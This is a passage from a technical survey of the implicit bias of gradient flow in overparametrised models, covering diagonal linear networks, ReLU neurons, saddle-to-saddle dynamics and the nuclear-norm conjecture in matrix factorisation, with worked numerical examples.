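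Requiring the Lie brackets to be zero is sufficient, but the known necessary condition is slightly weaker. If gradient flow is a mirror flow from every start and for every loss, then moving along any of the Lie brackets, including repeated ones, must leave β unchanged to first order. The paper conjectures that this weaker condition is also sufficient. Conversely, it proves that every mirror flow with a smooth potential comes from gradient flow on some commuting parametrisation. The proof relies on Nash's embedding theorem, so it gives no practical way to construct the parametrisation.

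### Changing the speed of the flow

Even if M⁻¹ is not a Hessian, the selected minimiser may still minimise an explicit function. Azulay and colleagues multiply M⁻¹ by a positive function g(β), which changes the flow's speed but not its path. If g(β)M⁻¹ is the Hessian of some function Q, the same optimality argument applies to Q.

For example, take a linear network with one hidden neuron, β = vw, where v is a number and w a vector, and suppose that v² = ‖w‖² at the start. This equality persists during training. Let r = ‖β‖ and let P be the projection onto the direction of β. Then M = r(I + P), and its inverse is

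M⁻¹ = (1/r)(I − P) + (1/(2r))P.

The Hessian of a function q(r) is (q′/r)(I − P) + q″P. To match M⁻¹ exactly, we would need q′ = 1 and q″ = 1/(2r), which is impossible. But if we multiply M⁻¹ by g = √r, we need q′ = √r and q″ = 1/(2√r), which are consistent. The flow therefore minimises

Q(β) = (2/3)‖β‖^(3/2) − β · β₀/√‖β₀‖

over the exact fits, where the second term makes ∇Q zero at the start. That term vanishes as the start shrinks to zero, leaving the exact fit with the smallest ‖β‖. This agrees with the result of Azulay and colleagues that a fully connected two-layer linear network with a vanishing start selects the least-norm predictor.

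### Diagonal linear networks

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, study a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own hidden units. Its coefficients are βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², where the subtraction allows either sign. Every weight starts at the same value α > 0, so all coefficients start at zero, but the parameters are not at a saddle point.

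Let g = ∇ℓ(β) = Xᵀ(Xβ − y). The flow is

duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ, dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ,

so the product uᵢvᵢ stays equal to α². We can therefore write uᵢ = αe^(sᵢ) and vᵢ = αe^(−sᵢ), where sᵢ starts at zero and changes at the rate −2gᵢ. Substituting into the model gives

βᵢ = α²(e^(2sᵢ) − e^(−2sᵢ)) = 2α² sinh(2sᵢ).

At the end of training, 2sᵢ = −4∫gᵢ dt. Since g is always a combination of the inputs, so is this integral, and the endpoint satisfies

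arcsinh(βᵢ/(2α²)) = (Xᵀν)ᵢ for some ν.

This is the optimality condition for a function whose i-th partial derivative is arcsinh(βᵢ/(2α²)). Integrating gives the penalty

Q(β) = Σᵢ [βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/(2α²)) − √(βᵢ² + 4α⁴) + 2α²].

Among all exact fits, gradient flow selects the one with the smallest Q. Woodworth and colleagues assumed that the flow reaches zero loss, and Li and colleagues later proved that it does whenever an exact fit exists.

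Given β, the conserved products determine the parameters through uᵢ² = (βᵢ + √(βᵢ² + 4α⁴))/2 and vᵢ = α²/uᵢ. If the n inputs are linearly independent, Γ has dimension 2d − n. The d conserved products leave d − n free dimensions, and minimising Q determines the point within them.

If α is large, the argument of arcsinh is small, so arcsinh(z) ≈ z and Q is close to Σᵢβᵢ²/(4α²). The flow then selects the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares, or ℓ2 norm. If α is small, arcsinh(z) ≈ ln(2z) for positive z, and

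Q(β) ≈ ln(1/α²) Σᵢ|βᵢ| + Σᵢ|βᵢ|(ln|βᵢ| − 1).

As α goes to zero, the first term dominates and the flow selects the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, or ℓ1 norm. Such fits tend to have many zero coefficients. (How the parameters move when α is very small is a separate question.)

### How small does α have to be?

With one training example, whose input is (2, 1) and target is 2, the constraint is 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. The minimum-ℓ1-norm solution is (1, 0), and the minimum-ℓ2-norm solution is (0.8, 0.4). For intermediate α, the optimality condition gives β₁ = 2α² sinh(2ν) and β₂ = 2α² sinh(ν), and the constraint determines ν. The table also shows a second example, with input (1, 0.9) and target 1, for which the minimum-ℓ1-norm solution is again (1, 0).

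| α | Selected β when 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 | Selected β when β₁ + 0.9β₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| large (ℓ2 limit) | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.552, 0.497) |
| 1 | (0.803, 0.394) | (0.553, 0.497) |
| 0.1 | (0.952, 0.097) | (0.627, 0.414) |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) | (0.730, 0.300) |
| towards 0 (ℓ1 limit) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

For α = 1 both answers are already very close to the ℓ2 limit, but how quickly they approach the ℓ1 limit as α shrinks depends heavily on the data. For small α, β₂ is about α in the first example. In the second it is about α^0.2, because the two inputs are nearly equally useful, so bringing β₂ down to 0.01 requires an α of about 10⁻¹⁰.

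Woodworth and colleagues prove general bounds with the same asymmetry. An α exponentially small in d/ε is enough to bring the ℓ1 norm within a factor 1 + ε of its minimum, while an α of order 1/√ε is enough to bring the squared ℓ2 norm equally close to its own. They suggest that this is why experiments have had trouble reaching the small-start limit. The bounds can be very pessimistic, though. For the first example with ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees this accuracy in the ℓ1 norm only for α below e^(−200), but α = 0.02 already gives an ℓ1 norm of 1.00995.

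### Depth

The deeper version of the model is βᵢ = uᵢ^L − vᵢ^L with L ≥ 3. The flow for uᵢ is now duᵢ/dt = −Lgᵢuᵢ^(L−1), and the flow for vᵢ has the opposite sign. The conserved quantity is therefore uᵢ^(2−L) + vᵢ^(2−L) instead of the product. For three layers it is 1/uᵢ + 1/vᵢ, which stays equal to 2/α. The same steps as before give

βᵢ = α^L h((Xᵀν)ᵢ), where h(t) = (1 − t)^(−L/(L−2)) − (1 + t)^(−L/(L−2)),

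with t between −1 and 1. The penalty has partial derivatives h⁻¹(βᵢ/α^L), which cannot exceed 1 in size and come close to ±1 as soon as |βᵢ| is much larger than α^L. A constant slope is exactly what the ℓ1 norm has. With two layers, the slope keeps growing logarithmically with the size of the coefficient, so the penalty approaches a multiple of the ℓ1 norm much more slowly.

We can compare the two depths fairly by starting both networks with the same value of uᵢ^L. In the second example of the table, the two-layer network with α = 0.01 starts with uᵢ² = 0.0001 and selects (0.730, 0.300). A three-layer network that starts with uᵢ³ = 0.0001 selects about (0.969, 0.035). Woodworth and colleagues likewise conclude that greater depth speeds up the transition to ℓ1 behaviour.

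These formulas assume gradient flow. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, extended them to gradient descent with finite steps, for any number of layers. If the steps are small enough, the parameters converge to an exact fit that minimises the same kind of Bregman divergence as under gradient flow, but from a starting point shifted by an amount at most proportional to the largest step size. Earlier work compared gradient descent with the flow step by step, which required exponentially small steps or allowed exponentially large errors.

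In the two-layer case, the shift comes from changes in the product uᵢvᵢ. A step of size η multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, so it multiplies the product by 1 − 4η²gᵢ². For the constraint 2β₁ + β₂ = 2 with α = 1 and η = 0.01, the first step reduces u₁v₁ from 1 to 0.9936 and u₂v₂ from 1 to 0.9984. Gradient descent therefore acts as if it had started from smaller weights, and the reduction is larger for coefficients with larger gradients. We can't calculate the exact shift in advance because it depends on every training step, but the theorem gives a bound that we can. The bound is weakest for small starting weights because it contains the divergence from the starting point to an exact fit, which grows without limit as those weights go to zero.

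### Unequal starting weights

If the weights belonging to coefficient i start at αᵢ, the penalty Q has αᵢ in place of α in its i-th term. When all the αᵢ are large, Q is close to Σᵢβᵢ²/(4αᵢ²), so a coefficient of a given size adds less to Q if its starting weights are larger. For the constraint 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, doubling the second coefficient's starting weights moves the large-α limit from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.5, 1). If all the weights shrink towards zero in fixed proportions, the limit no longer depends on those proportions and is the ordinary ℓ1 answer.

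The weights uᵢ and vᵢ may also start at different values, so that βᵢ is not zero at the start. Their product is still constant, and Li and colleagues show that the penalty becomes

R(β) = ¼ Σᵢ [βᵢ arcsinh(βᵢ/(2uᵢ(0)vᵢ(0))) − √(βᵢ² + 4uᵢ(0)²vᵢ(0)²) − βᵢ ln(uᵢ(0)/vᵢ(0))].

The last term tilts the penalty so that its lowest point is at the starting coefficients, βᵢ = uᵢ(0)² − vᵢ(0)².

Azulay and colleagues consider a third case, where the two layers have separate weights. Each coefficient is the difference of two products, each of one weight from each layer, and both products start with the same pair of values, p and q. The penalty is the earlier one with 2α² replaced by p² + q², apart from an overall factor. A small product pq is therefore not enough to bring the selected minimiser close to the ℓ1 answer. With p = 1 and q = 0.001, p² + q² is about 1, so the penalty is the same as for two equal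 weights of about 0.71. Two equal weights with the same product as p and q would each be about 0.032, and their squares would sum to 0.002. Balanced layers therefore approach the ℓ1 limit faster as the initial scale shrinks.

### A single ReLU neuron

*Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) studies a single neuron, which predicts σ(w · x), where σ is the ReLU function. If σ were strictly increasing, this would be a generalised linear model, for which the nearest-point rule holds whenever the flow reaches zero loss. With ReLU, an example with w · x < 0 contributes nothing to the gradient, so the set of examples that influence the flow can change during training.

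Their counterexample has three weights and three training examples:

- input (3, −1, 0), target 16
- input (4, 2, 0), target 18
- input (0, γ, γ), target 0, where γ ≥ 0 is adjustable.

The first two examples fix w₁ = 5 and w₂ = −1. For γ > 0, the third requires only that w₃ ≤ 1, because ReLU turns every negative value into the target, 0. The exact fits form a half-line, on which (5, −1, 0) has the least norm.

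The flow starts at w = 0, with the slope of ReLU at zero taken to be 1. At first, the first two examples push w₂ up. The third example is then active, and because its prediction is positive while its target is 0, its gradient pushes w₃ below zero. Later w₂ falls towards −1, the third example becomes inactive, and w₃ stops moving. The final value of w₃ depends on γ. Vardi and Shamir prove that it is 0 for γ = 0, between −0.045 and −0.035 for γ = 1, and between −0.22 and −0.2 for γ = 5.

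Suppose that, for every data set, the endpoint minimised the same function R(w) over the exact fits. The endpoints for γ = 0 and γ = 1 are both exact fits for both data sets. R must therefore have the same value at both points, and that value must be its minimum over all points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0.

Rotating all the inputs rotates the flow's path, and multiplying the targets by a positive number rescales it. The equality R(w) = R(w + v) therefore holds for every nonzero vector w and every perpendicular vector v of the right length relative to w. Two nearby vectors of equal length can reach a common point by adding such perpendicular vectors, so R has the same value at both. Repeating this shows that R depends only on the length of w. Since w + v is longer than w by a fixed factor, R has the same value at a sequence of lengths that grows without limit. R(w) is also the minimum along the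 whole ray from w in the direction v, so R never decreases as length increases and must be constant between successive lengths in the sequence. R is therefore constant everywhere except possibly at w = 0, so minimising it cannot determine which solution the flow selects. The result extends to any number of weights above three.

The theorem rules out only an exact description. For γ = 5, the norm of the endpoint is less than 0.1% above the least possible. More generally, Vardi and Shamir prove that for any non-decreasing activation, if the flow reaches an exact fit, it ends at most twice as far from its start as the nearest exact fit is. Let p be any exact fit. Along the flow,

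d/dt ½‖w − p‖² = −Σᵢ (σ(w · xᵢ) − σ(p · xᵢ)) σ′(w · xᵢ) (w · xᵢ − p · xᵢ).

Because σ never decreases, the first and last factors in each term never have opposite signs, so the distance to p never increases. If p is the exact fit nearest to the start, the triangle inequality implies that the endpoint is at most twice as far from the start as p is. When the flow starts at zero, the norm of the endpoint is therefore at most twice the smallest norm of any exact fit.

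A network with one hidden ReLU neuron, which predicts vσ(w · x), has a conserved quantity, ‖w‖² − v². As the starting parameters shrink to zero, so does this quantity, and the endpoint satisfies v = ‖w‖ in the limit. Vardi and Shamir argue that a function of the parameters can describe no more of the flow's selection than this equality, because any such function must be constant over the nonzero parameters that satisfy it. Their proof relies on an assumption about the limit of very small starts. They do not prove the assumption, but support it with simulations on the same data sets, with starting values of v as small as 0.00001.

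### Functions that also depend on the start

Vardi and Shamir fix the start at zero. In *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) allow a function G(w, w₀) of both the candidate minimiser w and the start w₀, such as ‖w − w₀‖. They describe two situations in which such a function fails.

In the first case, training starts from the same w₀ on two data sets and ends at two different points, each of which fits both data sets exactly. If the flow minimises G among the exact fits to each data set, G must be equal at the two points, so G doesn't determine which point the flow reaches on which data set. This can't happen under mirror flow on a linear model, because a strictly convex potential has only one minimiser on each flat set of exact fits.

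Zhang and colleagues give the example of a two-parameter model, a/(1 + e^(−wx)), trained on a single data point. The parameters that fit the point exactly form a curve in the (w, a) plane. The curve for input 1 with target 1 crosses the curve for input 12.307 with target 1.400 near (0.08, 1.92) and (0.92, 1.40). They traced the flow backwards from the first crossing for the first data set, and from the second crossing for the second, until the two paths met near (0.922, 2.868). The flow from that point reaches a different crossing for each data set.

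The sigmoid function is smooth and strictly increasing, and the Jacobian has full rank at every exact fit, so each curve satisfies the Morse–Bott condition. The impossibility therefore does not depend on the corner in ReLU. It arises because the output weight a is trainable. If a were fixed, the flow would select the nearest exact fit, because the activation is strictly increasing.

In the second situation, many data sets lead from the same start to the same endpoint, but their curves of exact fits pass through it in different directions. If G is differentiable, its derivative along each of these curves must be zero at the endpoint. When the directions span the whole space, the gradient of G with respect to w must be zero there. This happens with the model a ln(1 + e^(wx)), where a suitable target for each input makes the flow from (w, a) = (0.3, 1) end at (0.3, −1). Zhang and colleagues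 plot this for four inputs between 0.6 and 1.8. The distance ‖w − w₀‖ does not have zero gradient at that endpoint, so it cannot be the function G that the flow minimises. Other functions still could be, so this restriction is weaker than the first.

Zhang and colleagues give recipes for many more one-neuron networks with these properties, but some use an activation function designed for the purpose. Their first recipe makes G constant on a countable set of points, while Vardi and Shamir's function has to be constant almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues believe such overlaps are common in larger networks, but their proofs cover only small models.

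### Using the data in the description

If the function may depend on the data, an exact description always exists. Vardi and Shamir note that we can define the function as 0 at the flow's endpoint and 1 everywhere else. Like geodesic ridge, this does not help to predict the endpoint. A data-dependent description is useful only if it requires less information than the flow itself.

The proof of the factor-of-two bound lets us narrow down the endpoint without solving the differential equation. Along the flow, the distance to each exact fit never increases, so the endpoint is at least as close to every exact fit as the start was. To apply this, we only need to know the set of exact fits. In the ReLU example with γ > 0, these are the points (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 1. Comparing the endpoint with all of them shows that its third weight lies between −4.2 and 0, whereas the factor-of-two bound alone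 allows anything between −8.8 and 1. The true value for γ = 5 is about −0.2, so the lower limit is loose, but the sign is correct.

We can describe the endpoint exactly if we also know when the examples became active or inactive. While the set of active examples stays the same, the neuron follows the gradient flow of linear regression on those examples. After the last change, it therefore converges to the point that fits all the active examples and is nearest to its position at that change. In Vardi and Shamir's data, the last change happens when the third example becomes inactive, so the endpoint has w₁ = 5, w₂ = −1 and the value of w₃ at that moment. We still have to follow the flow until then to find that value.

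## What is selected when the start shrinks towards zero?

As the starting weights of a diagonal network shrink towards zero, gradient flow selects the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Researchers have looked for equally simple rules in other models. The limit needs care because the origin is often a saddle point of the loss. A flow that starts at the origin never moves, and the endpoint of a flow that starts nearby depends on the direction in which it leaves.

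### The jump of Φ at the origin

In the two-parameter example, ab is almost zero near the origin, so the flow is close to da/dt = b, db/dt = a. The sum a + b grows like e^t and the difference a − b shrinks like e^(−t). From a start at distance ε, the flow therefore takes time of about ln(1/ε) to get away from the origin. The product ab reaches ½ at t ≈ 7.6 from (0.001, 0) and at t ≈ 14.5 from (0.000001, 0). Starts this close to the origin end near (1, 1) if a + b > 0 and near (−1, −1) if a + b < 0. Every circle around the origin, however small, contains starts of both kinds, so Φ has no limit at the origin.

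The result depends on the order of the two limits. If time goes to infinity first and ε to zero second, the endpoints approach (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If ε goes to zero first, the flow stays at the saddle forever. *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks* (Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, 2023) notes that its small-start result also fails if the limits are exchanged.

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, prove a general version. Suppose a smooth flow has an unstable rest point where its linearisation has a single largest eigenvalue μ₁ > 0. (They treat a wider class of flows, but for gradient flow −μ₁ is the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian.) Starts that approach this point then follow one of only two limiting trajectories, after a delay of about (1/μ₁) ln(1/ε), provided their component along the top eigenvector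 does not vanish relative to the rest. The sign of this component determines which trajectory they follow. Near the rest point, this component grows faster than all the others, so by the time the flow has moved a noticeable distance, it has lost almost all other information about its start.

In the example, the top eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, and after the delay the limiting trajectory is a = b = 1/√(1 + e^(−2t)), or its mirror image. This trajectory leads directly to a minimiser. In larger models, the trajectory often leads to another saddle instead.

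### From saddle to saddle

If every input has its own pair of weights, with βᵢ = aᵢbᵢ, the two-parameter model becomes a two-layer diagonal network. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) describes this network's whole trajectory in the limit of vanishing initial weights. In the paper, the weights start at aᵢ = √2α and bᵢ = 0, so every coefficient βᵢ starts at zero.

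Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ, and give each coefficient a score sᵢ that starts at zero and changes at the rate −gᵢ. As in Woodworth and colleagues' version of the network, the coefficients are hyperbolic sines of the scores:

βᵢ = α² sinh(2sᵢ).

When α is small, a coefficient is negligible until the magnitude of its score approaches ln(1/α). For α = 10⁻⁶, this threshold is 13.8. A score of 10 gives a coefficient of 0.0002, while a score of 14 gives 0.72.

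Now divide both the scores and time by ln(1/α) and let α go to zero. Each rescaled score stays between −1 and 1. A coefficient can be positive only while its score is 1 and negative only while its score is −1. Moves between saddles take no time on this scale, so the limiting path is constant except for jumps. The following algorithm lists the saddles, starting with all coefficients and scores at zero:

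1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current saddle, and stop if it is zero.
2. Let each score change at the rate −gᵢ until a score that was not already at that limit reaches 1 or −1.
3. Move to the coefficients that minimise the loss under sign constraints: βᵢ ≥ 0 where the score is 1, βᵢ ≤ 0 where it is −1, and βᵢ = 0 elsewhere.
4. Return to step 1.

For example, suppose the training data are input (3, 1, 1) with target 2 and input (0, 1, 0) with target 3. The exact fits form the line β₂ = 3, 3β₁ + β₃ = −1. The table shows the path, with times in units of ln(1/α).

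| Coefficients | Loss | Time of departure | Scores at departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 6.5 | 0.167 | (1, 0.833, 0.333) |
| (0.667, 0, 0) | 4.5 | 0.222 | (1, 1, 0.333) |
| (0, 2.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1.556 | (−1, 1, −0.333) |
| (−0.333, 3, 0) | 0 | never | |

The first coefficient, β₁, becomes positive, returns to zero, and finally becomes negative. The flow can't jump straight to the exact fit at time 0.222, because β₁ would have to be negative while its score is still 1. The score takes another 1.333 units of time to fall to −1. The endpoint has the smallest ℓ1 norm of all exact fits, but the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (−0.3, 3, −0.1).

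Pesme and Flammarion prove that, for almost all data, the algorithm ends at the minimum-ℓ1-norm solution after finitely many steps, and that the loss falls at every step. They also prove that the rescaled flow converges to the algorithm's path as α → 0, except at the jump times. If the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and a sparse exact fit has coefficients of clearly different sizes, the coefficients become nonzero one at a time, largest first, and none returns to zero. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and in their experiments the flow at a given α matched the path less closely after each saddle.

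The scores add up gradients over the whole path, so a coefficient can reach its threshold before another whose current gradient is larger. Contrary to a common belief, the flow therefore doesn't always leave a saddle in the direction of most negative curvature, which in this model would always activate the coefficient with the largest current gradient. Pesme and Flammarion point out that the curvature rule corresponds to a different algorithm, orthogonal matching pursuit, which doesn't always end at the minimum-ℓ1-norm solution. Their own algorithm already existed in compressed sensing, where its inventors had developed it for a different purpose.

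### Deeper diagonal networks

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the algorithm to deeper diagonal networks and to a broader class of two-layer diagonal networks. The thresholds 1 and −1 become tᵢ⁺ and −tᵢ⁻, which can differ between coefficients and between signs. The endpoint then minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm, to which a positive βᵢ contributes tᵢ⁺βᵢ and a negative one contributes tᵢ⁻|βᵢ|.

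With two layers, the thresholds depend only on the curvature of each coefficient, as a function of its own parameters, at zero. With three or more, they also depend on the proportions of the starting weights, however small those weights are. For three layers with weights a, b and c, where c starts as the smallest of the three in size, the positive threshold is

t⁺ = ∫ dx / (√(x² + a₀² − c₀²) √(x² + b₀² − c₀²)), from x = c₀ to ∞,

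where a₀, b₀ and c₀ are the starting weights divided by their overall scale s, with a₀b₀ > 0. Doubling all three for one coefficient halves its thresholds, and so halves its cost in the norm.

This can change which inputs the network uses. On a data set with four inputs and two examples, Zhao and colleagues find that minimising the ordinary ℓ1 norm gives (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20). Halving the first coefficient's weight in the norm changes the solution to (1, 0, 0, −0.71). Both fits are sparse, but they share only the fourth input.

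The flow also leaves the origin much more slowly in deeper networks. The waiting time grows like ln(1/s) with two layers but like 1/s with three. At s = 0.001, these expressions are about 7 and 1,000. The theorem assumes that only one coefficient reaches its threshold at a time, and covers only the limit s → 0. A two-layer experiment approximated that limit by starting the weights at a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰ and using high-precision arithmetic.

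*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) adapts Pesme and Flammarion's proof to networks whose path begins at pretrained, nonzero coefficients. The scores then also start at nonzero values, so the pretrained coefficients influence the order of the later jumps.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In matrix factorisation, the model is a matrix W = UUᵀ or W = UVᵀ, and the training data are some of its entries or other linear measurements of it. The rank of W corresponds to the number of nonzero coefficients in a diagonal network, and its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) corresponds to the ℓ1 norm. It was therefore natural to expect small starts to select the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm.

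Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, stated this as a formal conjecture for W = UUᵀ. They considered running the flow to its end from any full-rank starting matrix multiplied by α. They conjectured that if the endpoints converge as α → 0 and the limit fits the data, then the limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all positive semidefinite exact fits. In their experiments, gradient descent from small starts recovered a 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, even though U was large enough to represent a matrix of any rank.

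They proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, with W starting at αI. Commuting symmetric matrices share an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors. In that basis W starts diagonal and stays diagonal, so the problem reduces to a diagonal network with nonnegative coefficients, and the nuclear norm becomes the ℓ1 norm.

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) extended this proof to products of any number of matrices. The special case therefore predicts that depth makes no difference, but it did in their experiments on completing 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10. With many observed entries, the factorisations ended close to the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. With few observed entries, they ended at matrices with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a continuous measure of how many singular values are substantial.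 This effect was stronger with three factors than with two.

Their analysis suggests that this happens because large singular values grow faster than small ones, an effect that is stronger in deeper products. With N factors and a balanced start, each singular value σ changes at a speed proportional to σ^(2−2/N). The exponent is 1 for two factors and 4/3 for three.

### A matrix whose norm grows without limit

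Razin and Cohen (2020) give a 2 × 2 matrix example in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*. The two off-diagonal entries must equal 1, the lower right entry must equal 0, and the upper left entry w is free. The nuclear norm is smallest at w = 0.

Every exact fit has determinant −1, but the flow never changes the sign of the determinant. If the determinant starts positive, it stays positive, so w times the lower right entry must remain larger than the product of the off-diagonal entries. As the loss tends to zero, that product tends to 1 and the lower right entry tends to 0, so w must grow without limit. Every norm of the matrix then tends to infinity, while its distance from the set of rank-one matrices tends to zero. With the usual random starts, the initial determinant is positive with probability ½, however small the weights are. Razin and Cohen prove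 that the loss does tend to zero for two factors whose product starts at a positive multiple of the identity. For other starts and depths, they rely on experiments.

This does not strictly refute the conjecture, which assumes that the endpoints converge. But norm and rank can conflict even without divergence. If the lower right entry must equal 0.01 instead of 0, an exact fit with a nonnegative determinant needs w ≥ 100, whereas the nuclear norm is smallest at w = 0.01.

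### Greedy low-rank learning

Li, Luo and Lyu describe the selected minimiser with an algorithm instead of a norm. The algorithm starts from W = 0, adds a small component along the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and trains the resulting rank-one matrix until the loss stops falling. While the loss is still above its minimum, the algorithm keeps adding one component at a time and training all the components together.

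In the simplest case, every entry of the target matrix is observed, its eigenvalues μᵢ are positive, and W starts at αI. Each eigenvalue of W follows its own S-shaped curve from α to μᵢ, rising sharply at about time ln(1/α)/(2μᵢ). The largest eigenvalue rises first, and W passes close to the target's best approximations of rank 1, 2, 3 and so on.

For general data, they prove that the first stage of the flow matches the algorithm whenever one escape direction is strictly the best. If this rank-one stage ends at an exact fit, the flow from small starts ends there too. They use this to construct a 4 × 4 counterexample to the conjecture, in which the observed entries are 1 and a large number R, and W must be positive semidefinite. For R = 100, the smallest nuclear norm is 400, attained by a rank-two matrix, but the flow ends at a rank-one matrix with nuclear norm 20,002. The endpoints converge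 and fit the data, so this example does refute the conjecture.

The result for later stages assumes that the flow arrives at each saddle with a component along the best escape direction that doesn't vanish relative to its other components. This can fail in diagonal networks, because the inactive coefficients arrive with sizes that are different powers of α. In the example with three coefficients, β₂ is of order α^(1/3) and β₃ is of order α^(4/3) when the flow leaves zero. This is why the diagonal algorithm has to store the scores, while greedy low-rank learning uses only the current gradient.

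### Is the answer the smallest rank?

The counterexamples make it tempting to replace "smallest nuclear norm" with "smallest rank", but this rule fails too. Let W = UUᵀ be a 2 × 2 matrix whose two diagonal entries must equal 1, with the off-diagonal entry unobserved. If u₁ and u₂ are the rows of U, the flow is

duᵢ/dt = (1 − ‖uᵢ‖²)uᵢ.

Each row changes its length but not its direction, so the final off-diagonal entry is the cosine of the angle between the starting rows, whatever their size. W ends with rank 1 only if the rows start parallel, even though the all-ones matrix, which has rank 1, always fits the data. Every exact fit has nuclear norm 2, so minimising the nuclear norm doesn't select one either. Li, Luo and Lyu's theorem does not apply here because two escape directions are equally good.

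Arora and colleagues construct related cases with three or more factors, each starting at a multiple of the identity. If the limit as the start shrinks towards zero exists and fits the data, it has the smallest nuclear norm, but it is not even a local minimum of certain functions that approximate the rank more closely than the nuclear norm does.

The conjecture is therefore false, but researchers have not found a function to replace the nuclear norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that low-rank recovery still holds under the restricted isometry property, which requires the measurements to roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. In such cases, however, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm is usually also the one with the smallest rank, so successful recovery is not evidence for one explanation over the other. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form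 Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) lists practical questions that the greedy account leaves open, such as how small a random start must be and when to stop training to obtain a particular rank. For realistic nonlinear networks, Chou and colleagues still describe the preference for simple solutions as a conjecture.

Shrinking the start can also change the selected parameters without changing the predictions. Varre and colleagues study a two-layer linear network whose output weights start at zero and whose hidden layer starts with all its singular values equal to √(2γ). For every γ > 0, the flow selects the predictor with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Suppose there is one output and this predictor has norm 1. For γ = 1, the hidden layer ends with one singular value of 1.55 and the rest at 1.41. For γ = 0.01, the largest is 1.005 and the rest are 0.14, so the layer is close to rank one and dominated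 by the single feature that the prediction needs.

### ReLU networks with orthogonal inputs

*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) gives the most complete positive result for two-layer ReLU networks. It assumes that the training inputs are orthogonal to one another and that each neuron's output weight starts with the same size as its vector of input weights. If the starting scale λ is small enough, the flow reaches zero loss. As λ → 0, its endpoint converges to an exact fit with the smallest parameter norm.

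An example with two orthogonal inputs of length 1 and targets 3 and 4 shows the mechanism. While the network's output is close to zero, a neuron with a positive output weight that responds to both inputs turns towards (3, 4). The time this takes doesn't depend on λ, but growing to a noticeable size takes time of order ln(1/λ), so the neurons align long before they noticeably affect the output. Apart from a constant factor in time, the aligned neurons grow like e^(5t), because (3, 4) has length 5, while a neuron that responds only to the first input grows like e^(3t). When the aligned neurons fit the data, this neuron has a size of only about λ^0.4, which tends to zero with λ.

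The aligned neurons act as a single neuron. Its output weight v and input weights w satisfy vw = (3, 4) and v = ‖w‖, so the squared parameter norm is 10. Using a separate neuron for each input would give 2·3 + 2·4 = 14. If some targets are negative, a second group of neurons fits them, and between the two fits the flow passes close to a saddle.

The theorem also requires that, for each sign, at least one neuron at initialisation has an output weight of that sign and responds to every input whose target has that sign. With 20 positive targets, a random neuron meets the requirement for the positive sign with probability 2⁻²¹, about one in two million, so the necessary width grows exponentially with the number of examples.

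Vardi and Shamir's counterexamples show that no function of the parameters can describe the selection for all data sets, so some restriction on the inputs is necessary. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion expect the least-norm result to hold well beyond orthogonal inputs, with some degenerate exceptions, but they doubt that it holds for the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs.

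### When early alignment prevents an exact fit

In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) study the alignment phase for general inputs. They show that, for small enough starts, nearly all neurons either turn towards one of a few directions determined by the data or stop responding to any training example and never move again.

Neurons that align early in training can later separate. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyses two neurons trained on an unlimited supply of normally distributed inputs. When the initial weights are small, both neurons turn towards the same direction and grow together until they approach a saddle. The flow then escapes the saddle, and the neurons separate. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) studies the flow near such saddles in a wider class of networks, when some of the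 weights are still zero.

In other cases the flow gets stuck. Boursier and Flammarion construct a simple data set on which the flow from a small start converges to a stationary point with positive loss, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited training time. Earlier theorems guaranteed that infinitely wide networks reach a global minimum, but they relied on neurons continuing to point in all directions, and early alignment can prevent this.

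Extra neurons may not help, partly because of the rank of the Jacobian J. Suppose that, after alignment, each neuron responds either to all the training examples or to none. The network is then linear in its input on these data, and each row of J is a linear function of the corresponding input. The rank of J is therefore at most the number of input dimensions, however many neurons there are. With three examples in two dimensions, the rank is at most 2, so the gradient can vanish even when the errors are nonzero.

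## What does weak weight decay do after the flow has arrived?

Plain gradient flow stops at Γ, because the gradient of the loss is zero there. In practice, training often includes weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero in proportion to its size. The flow becomes

dw/dt = −∇L(w) − λw,

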